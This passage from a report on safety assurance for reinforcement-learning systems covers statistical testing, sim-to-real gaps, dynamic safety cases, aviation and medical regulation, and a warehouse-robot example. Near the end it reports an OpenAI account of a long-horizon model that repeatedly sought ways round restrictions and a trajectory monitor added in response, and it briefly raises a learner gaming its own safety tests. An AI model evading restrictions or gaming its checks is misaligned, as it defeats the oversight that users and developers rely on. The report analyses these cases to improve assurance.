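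Their experiments also show how hard it is to choose the safest policy by random testing. After 500,000 random episodes divided among 50 humanoid policies, 36 had not failed once, so the test could not rank them. The policy chosen by importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Even failures much more common than the humanoid's take a lot of random testing to measure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that the control policy of a Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. Observing 100 failures through random testing would take about 280,000 episodes. At that rate, 50 episodes on the physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of including a failure.

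Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner did not use RL, but testing an RL planner poses the same problem. They added errors to the truck's estimate of where a nearby vehicle was. The truck never crashed in 2,000 simulations with random errors, but an RL agent that had learned to choose harmful errors caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 simulations. A different search method caused crashes in only about 3%, but with more varied and more plausible errors.

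Both searches looked for errors that would cause crashes, so neither percentage is a failure rate for the truck on the road. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the second method's nine crashes to the planner. In the other four, the truck eventually needed to brake harder than it physically could. For a safety case, this diagnosis is more useful than the crash percentage because engineers can act on it.

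### From the simulator to the physical machine

Even very large tests can run quickly in a simulator. Tomilin and colleagues found that Safety-Gymnasium, where the delivery vehicle trained, reached peak speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on three tasks. At those speeds, 160,000 missions of 250 steps would take between half an hour and four hours. But more simulated missions only reduce the sampling error. If the simulator makes the vehicle look ten points better than it is, the measured rate will still be off by about ten points after 160,000 missions.

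*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) measures the gap between simulation and reality for an RL policy that steers a small boat towards floating waste. After training in one simulator, the policy was tested in 210 trials in a second simulator with its own physics and 210 matching trials on the water. Each set of trials covered 15 target positions in each of 14 conditions, and a trial succeeded if the boat came within 15 centimetres of the target on its first approach.

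| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Strong combined disturbances | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trained without the thruster's rate limit | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| The same, with delayed position data | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

In the other nine conditions, the boat succeeded every time in both settings. Most of the trouble came from a control unit that limits how quickly the thrust can change. A policy trained without this limit swerved badly. The second simulator, which included the limit, predicted the swerving almost exactly, so a team could have caught the mistake before testing the boat on the water.

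With only fifteen trials per condition, even a perfect score supports a success rate of just about 82%, and the difference between 14 and 11 successes could be chance. The study is good evidence that the simulator represents the boat's movement well, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

Robot arms have shown larger gaps. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every policy it tested, mostly general-purpose models rather than RL controllers, did better in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 points. Matched simulated and real attempts had the same outcome only 56% to 91% of the time. Of the pairs that differed, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. Part of the reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

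*HANDFUL* also tested its method on a physical hand by replaying movements that had succeeded in simulation. These worked in 27% to 67% of attempts, depending on the task, with 15 attempts per task. The hand followed each recorded movement to the end whatever happened, so these results probably exaggerate the gap between simulation and reality for a policy that can react.

Simulated success is not always a safe upper bound on real-world success, although *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating it as one. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), the simulator varied conditions so widely that success rates were often lower there than on the real robot. Yet several rival methods did well in simulation and then failed on hardware. Because simulation can err in either direction, no standard correction will work for every project.

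*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes using Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a policy will meet a real-world threshold, given its simulated score. Suppose half of a team's policies are good enough in reality, and 95% of those pass in simulation, but so do 40% of the others. A policy that passes in simulation then has about a 70% chance of being good enough in reality. To estimate these percentages, the team needs real-world results for earlier policies, including some that did badly.

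A team with one robot will struggle to run enough test missions. Fifty physical missions would measure the delivery vehicle's success rate to within about 14 percentage points, so they could miss a gap of 10 points. Rare failures are even harder to measure because they may depend on details, such as a wheel slipping, that ordinary missions seldom test.

### What model checking adds

Model checking with PRISM calculates answers instead of counting outcomes, but those answers are still subject to the sampling error in the 5,000 trials behind the Markov chain. The 60.4% success rate is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so neither it nor the direct tests demonstrate that the 60% requirement is met.

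The error can be much larger in states the vehicle rarely visits. If the vehicle reached some state ten times and never collided on the next step, the chain gives that collision a probability of zero, although the true figure could be as high as 26%. Testers can replace each estimate with a range and calculate the worst result those ranges allow. In a chain with 1,000 estimated probabilities, however, about 50 of the 95% ranges would miss the true value, so testers would have to widen them.

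A chain is most useful for combining evidence from different tests. Testers could estimate the chance of entering a narrow gap from ordinary missions, and the chance of a collision from missions that start in the gap. If the results were 1% and 2%, the combined risk would be 0.02%, which is too small to measure well with 5,000 ordinary missions. This calculation is valid only if the missions that start in the gap resemble real arrivals. The chain would also need to record the vehicle's direction. Imrie and colleagues' version leaves this out, and running more trials would not correct the omission.

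### Statistical evidence or proof?

Supporters of statistical evidence argue that a safety case can rest on measured reliability, as long as the tests reflect how people will use the system. Dong, Huang and colleagues develop this view for classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2023). They break down safety targets for the whole system into requirements for the learned component. They then estimate the component's reliability from evidence of robustness and an operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in use. They also provide templates for the resulting probabilistic arguments.

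Whether a system passes can depend on the profile. The delivery vehicle averaged 15.51 unsafe steps from random starts and 23.48 from starts near the obstacle. If more than about 56% of a warehouse's missions started near the obstacle, the overall average would exceed 20. The profile is harder to write for an RL policy, because the policy's actions determine many of the situations it meets.

People who favor formal proof can point to Uesato and colleagues' example, in which the company would have to drive 300 million miles again after every retraining. A proof covers every state in its model, including states that no tester would think of. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest supplementing their perturbation tests with formal verification for the most critical situations. But a proof is only as reliable as its model, and checking the model requires measurements.

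The two kinds of evidence work well together if the system has a separate safety monitor. Suppose the delivery vehicle's collision limit were one in 10,000 missions. Its tests suggest that the policy alone could collide on up to 8% of them, so the monitor could miss at most one in 800 of those collisions. Testers could show this with about 2,400 dangerous approaches in which the monitor always stopped the vehicle, instead of 30,000 complete missions. A proof that the monitor works could replace most of those approaches, leaving the physical tests to check the proof's assumptions about brakes and sensors. The testers would have to use approaches that the policy produces, on the floors where it will drive.

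## May the policy or its environment change after approval?

The tests in a safety case cover one policy in one environment, and both can change once the system is in service. If the delivery vehicle keeps learning in a warehouse, within a week it may drive in ways nobody has tested. Some engineers therefore want all learning to stop before approval. Others argue that the warehouse will change anyway, so the vehicle and its safety case both have to adapt.

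### The case for stopping

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view of safety cases and proposes an alternative. Traditionally, a safety case establishes enough confidence at design time to approve a system for service, and its argument should not need frequent updates. On this view, if experience in service forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with.

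Barring developers from rewriting the safety argument after a surprise is strict, but it holds them to their original claims. If they could rewrite it every time, no surprise would count as evidence against it.

A fixed policy also lets evidence build up. Suppose 100 delivery vehicles run the same frozen policy and each completes 30 missions without a collision. Those 3,000 missions are enough to show with 95% confidence that the policy collides on fewer than one mission in 1,000. If each vehicle had learned from its own missions, there would be 100 different policies, each with only 30 missions of evidence. Thirty missions without a collision show only that a policy collides on fewer than about one mission in ten, and even that overstates the evidence, because each policy would have kept changing during its 30 missions.

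Learning in service has its own dangers. The vehicle would have to keep exploring among people who never agreed to take part in its training. It could also get worse at avoiding obstacles if a long period without accidents cleared the collisions from its replay buffer. If the vehicle hurt someone, investigators could reproduce its decision only if it had saved the weights it was using at that moment.

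### The case for adapting

Bragg and Habli observe that a safety case stays valid only while its predictions hold. They think nobody can predict the future states of a system that learns, so constraints chosen at design time can't assure its safety for its whole life. They borrow the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between "Safety-I" and "Safety-II". Under Safety-I, engineers try to anticipate failures and make sure that as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-II, they try to make sure that as many things as possible go right, which depends on the system's ability to adjust to situations nobody foresaw.

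Bragg and Habli argue that preventing a system from learning can itself be dangerous. If a delivery vehicle's brakes wear down, a frozen policy will keep braking at the same distance from a wall, while a policy that learns could start to brake earlier. They add that a learner may find ways to reduce risk that no human would think of. Tight constraints would limit it to its designers' idea of what is safe, which may be too pessimistic.

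Their safety argument begins with the claim that the RL system is acceptably safe, with "acceptably safe", "system" and "environment" all defined. They support it by arguing over the conditions the system can be in as it changes:

- Safe configuration: the system's present behaviour is safe. Bragg and Habli expect the evidence to come from verification and validation, including checks during operation. For the delivery vehicle, the claim would be that today's policy meets its limits on today's floor.
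- Safe reconfiguration: when the system changes its behaviour in response to a reward or a penalty, it introduces no new hazard. A vehicle that learns to brake earlier must not also learn to swerve towards people.
- Safe transition: if the system can't reconfigure safely, it can reach a fail-safe state without causing harm on the way. Bragg and Habli mention a car that keeps control until its speed and the conditions are suitable for handing over to the driver.
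- Fail-safe state: once there, the system is safe, though it may do very little. A parked delivery vehicle usually qualifies, but not if it has parked across a fire exit.

The argument also depends on recognising when the current configuration has stopped being safe. Bragg and Habli propose using leading indicators, warning signs that appear before an accident, such as a gradual increase in stopping distance. They acknowledge that choosing good indicators requires understanding how the policy behaves. Their diagram has no separate claim that the system will detect the warning signs in time, and a real safety case would need one.

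In 2018 these were claims without evidence, which Bragg and Habli left outside the scope of their paper. Later work has supported some of them much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence since 2018 | What remains undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
| Safe configuration | Processes and test methods for fixed policies, such as AMLAS-RL and RL-STPA | A published AMLAS-RL example that passes all six stages |
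| Safe reconfiguration | Shields that limit the risk while an agent learns | Protection when the shield's model of the environment is wrong |
| Safe transition | Run-time assurance, with a service record on fighter jets | Evidence for policies that trigger the backup often |
| Fail-safe state | Simple cases, such as a ground vehicle that stops | Systems with no safe way to stop |

Sepsis treatment belongs in the last row. A system that controlled the doses by itself could not simply switch off the vasopressor, because Jia and colleagues identified a sudden change in dose as a hazard.

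Safe reconfiguration is the claim that matters most for continued learning. A policy could in principle keep learning behind a shield like Goodall and Belardinelli's, but the shield's guarantee requires an accurate model of the environment, and a policy is usually allowed to keep learning because the environment has changed. If a new floor makes the shield's model wrong, the guarantee no longer holds just as the vehicle starts to experiment.

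### Safety cases that change too

If the system changes, its safety case has to be updated. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a way to do this, using an example from aviation. Bragg and Habli summarise the approach in three principles.

1. Compute confidence in the safety of current operations, and update the reasoning about it, before something goes wrong. For the delivery vehicle, software might recalculate the collision rate after every shift.
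2. Make the safety infrastructure more formal. Software can't update a claim that exists only as a paragraph of prose, so each claim needs a defined link to the measurements that support it.
3. Divide the work between software and people. Software might update the numbers, while an engineer decides whether the argument still holds.

The first principle is harder to follow than it looks. Suppose the delivery vehicle has had 27 collisions in 500 missions, a rate of 5.4%, when somebody polishes the floor. It then collides eight times in the next 50 missions. If the safety case combines the old and new missions, the rate is 35 in 550, or 6.4%, which is well below the 10% limit, even though the rate since the polishing is 16%. At the old rate, eight or more collisions would occur in only about one in 200 sets of 50 missions, so the polished floor has very probably increased the collision rate.

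The software therefore has to look for change as well as accumulate data, and the team has to choose how sensitive its alarm should be. An alarm set at eight collisions in 50 missions would go off falsely about once in 10,000 missions. An alarm set at five would respond sooner but go off falsely far more often.

General methods for computing confidence in a whole argument don't handle change any better. According to the dissertation *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, quantitative methods can't yet account for how dynamic aspects affect confidence, and they can't handle "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. The dissertation proposes a method that expresses confidence in words as well as numbers. This may suit the engineers who read the case, but somebody would still have to specify which of those words mean that the vehicle should stop.

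*Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* builds a dynamic safety case from connected modules, so that software can recheck design-time assumptions when a system reconfigures itself. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* applies dynamic safety cases to robots that work beside people. It examines which parts of a case a team can monitor, assess and update, and looks for performance indicators in features such as limits on force and speed. These robots are a good place to start because force and speed are easy to measure, but measuring whether an RL policy has learned something dangerous is harder.

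Progress has been slow. Eight years after the original proposal, Denney and colleagues still described their work on extending safety cases to cover operational updates as ongoing.

Bragg and Habli also consider a more radical version, in which the RL system produces its own safety argument and evidence as it learns. They call this idea "highly contentious", with good reason. A policy that can exploit a badly written reward might also exploit a badly written test of its own safety, and the safety case would then appear to improve while the risk increased. An independent team should at least control the measurements and the limits.

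### A frozen policy in a changing environment

Even if learning stops and the policy's weights stay fixed, a change in the environment can make the policy unsafe. The simulated forest drone used the same policy in every wind, yet it succeeded on only 55% of flights at 9 m/s. The robot arm that Haider and colleagues tested had accidents in about half its attempts with a larger box. In both studies the researchers changed the simulation on purpose, so the results don't show how often such changes happen in service.

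In the drone study, the developers also adapted the policy successfully by training with more wind, which raised the 55% to 95%. They did this in the simulator and could test the new policy before anyone flew it. A ban on learning in service still allows this kind of retraining, provided somebody notices the change in wind and grounds the drone until the new policy is ready.

People can change a policy's environment by using the policy in ways the tests didn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways after the company gave some of its staff access. Tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Some of its steps looked acceptable on their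 own, but the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. Finally, it added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions, whereas many existing controls check one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

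This supports Imrie and colleagues' argument that safety depends on sequences of steps. It also resembles Bragg and Habli's scheme, with a pause as the fail-safe state and a tested update as the reconfiguration. OpenAI does not describe the model as learning while staff used it, so the failures came from a difference between the tests and real use. Freezing the model would not have prevented these failures.

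The evidence for the repair is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It gives no numbers, but judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. The replays couldn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and the safeguards' designers had already seen the incidents. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is useful evidence but covers a short period. Another weakness is that the user who dismisses an alert may be the person who most wants the task finished.

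### What regulators allow

Aviation regulators have so far favoured fixed policies. They have also been slow to cover RL at all, even when the learning has stopped.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a series of concept papers in preparation for binding rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers supervised learning in detail and unsupervised learning in part, and leaves RL to a later issue. EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation engineers grade airborne components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning at level C or below and unsupervised learning only at level D.

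Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds RL and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. A delivery drone with an RL policy and no pilot would need both additions. The consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 a proposal in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

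The rulemaking lags behind the concept papers. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or work with people, and EASA will extend them to RL later. A summary on the drone website 120magl lists systems that learn online among the exclusions, which would rule out a policy that keeps learning in flight.

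Manufacturers will also rely on an industry standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Its committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. The first issue would cover only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, up to level C for aircraft. The committee says this restriction limits risk by preventing online learning. It adds that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

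But a frozen RL policy doesn't learn online either. The draft would exclude it because of how it was trained, even though it behaves as fixed software afterwards. Freezing a policy therefore meets only one of the draft's two conditions. A reasonable explanation for the exclusion is that rules written around labelled datasets give an assessor little help with a reward function or a simulator.

The committee plans to include RL in a second issue of the standard. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish the first issue in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 ballot comments. In late October 2026, the European committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. It also listed a separate report on what the standard lacks for RL, with a target of 30 June 2027. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap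 for AI safety also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

Since the end of 2022, American law has offered a compromise for medical devices by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

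For a sepsis system like the one Jia and colleagues studied, such a plan might allow retraining on a new hospital's records if the share of patients with sudden dose changes stays below a stated limit. The regulator would then approve both the first policy and a procedure for producing later ones. This works for changes the manufacturer can foresee, but it doesn't permit a policy to alter itself in ways nobody has described.

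EASA's conference paper shows that a fixed model still needs attention after approval. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour in use, all of which can affect a frozen policy.

### Replacing the warehouse floor

Suppose somebody has built the delivery vehicle, and an improved policy has passed all six stages of AMLAS-RL. The warehouse then replaces its concrete floor with a smoother one, which reduces the vehicle's braking deceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s². The developers raise the collision penalty from 10 points to 20 and train a new policy.

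These changes spread through the safety case in different ways. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect", because requirements, arguments and evidence all depend on one another. The table shows which change reopens each part:

| Stage | What reopens | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Floor: the description of the environment and the hazard analysis for braking and turning | The limits on success, unsafe steps and collisions, unless the analysis finds a reason to change them |
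| 2. Safety requirements | Floor: any new requirement from stage 1, such as a maximum stopping distance | The existing requirements and their formulas |
| 3. Data management | Floor: the accuracy of the simulator. Reward: the balance of the agent's experience | The models of the vehicle's shape and the warehouse layout |
| 4. Model learning | Reward: the reasons for its terms and the list of exploits. Weights: the internal test results | The reasons for choosing the algorithm |
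| 5. Verification | Floor and weights: every result about the vehicle's behaviour | The test software and the structure of the formal model, but not its probabilities |
| 6. Deployment | Floor: the stopping tests. Weights: the trial missions | Checks of the wiring and the emergency stop button |

The new floor means the team has to re-examine claims in most of the stages, even though the policy hasn't changed. At 2 m/s the vehicle now needs 2.7 metres to stop instead of 2.2, so any safety monitor needs the new figure. A shiny surface might also reflect the range sensors' signals differently, so the team has to check the simulated sensors as well as the friction.

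Under the old reward, on a 2-metre trip with β = 1, staying parked scores better than driving if the crash rate is above about 18%. The new reward doubles the penalty, which lowers this threshold to about 9.5%. This is closer to the 10% limit, but early in training the agent will probably crash more often than that, and it may learn not to move. So although the developers changed the reward to prevent collisions, the claim that needs the closest attention after the change is the 60% success rate.

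Because the weights are new, the team has to recheck everything it learned by watching the old policy drive. The old error log is still a useful source of difficult situations to test, but it no longer describes the vehicle's likely mistakes. If only the weights had changed, through another training run with the same reward and simulator, the first two stages and most of stage 3 would have remained valid, though the team would still have to check which states the new agent had visited in training.

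In the meantime, the warehouse can't return to the previous policy, as developers often plan to do when an update goes wrong, because that policy is approved only for a floor that no longer exists. Limiting the vehicles to 1.75 m/s would bring the stopping distance back under 2.2 metres, but slower missions take more steps and so use more energy. The published policy's successful missions used little more than a third of the energy supply on average, so most of them would still succeed. However, a policy as close to its 60% limit as the published one might no longer meet it, so even this temporary measure needs testing.

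The team could have avoided much of this work by training and verifying the original policy for any braking rate from 0.7 to 1 m/s², and setting the monitor for the lowest rate. The new floor would then have fallen within the approved environment, and the warehouse would only have had to measure the braking on the new surface and check the sensors before letting the vehicles back onto it.
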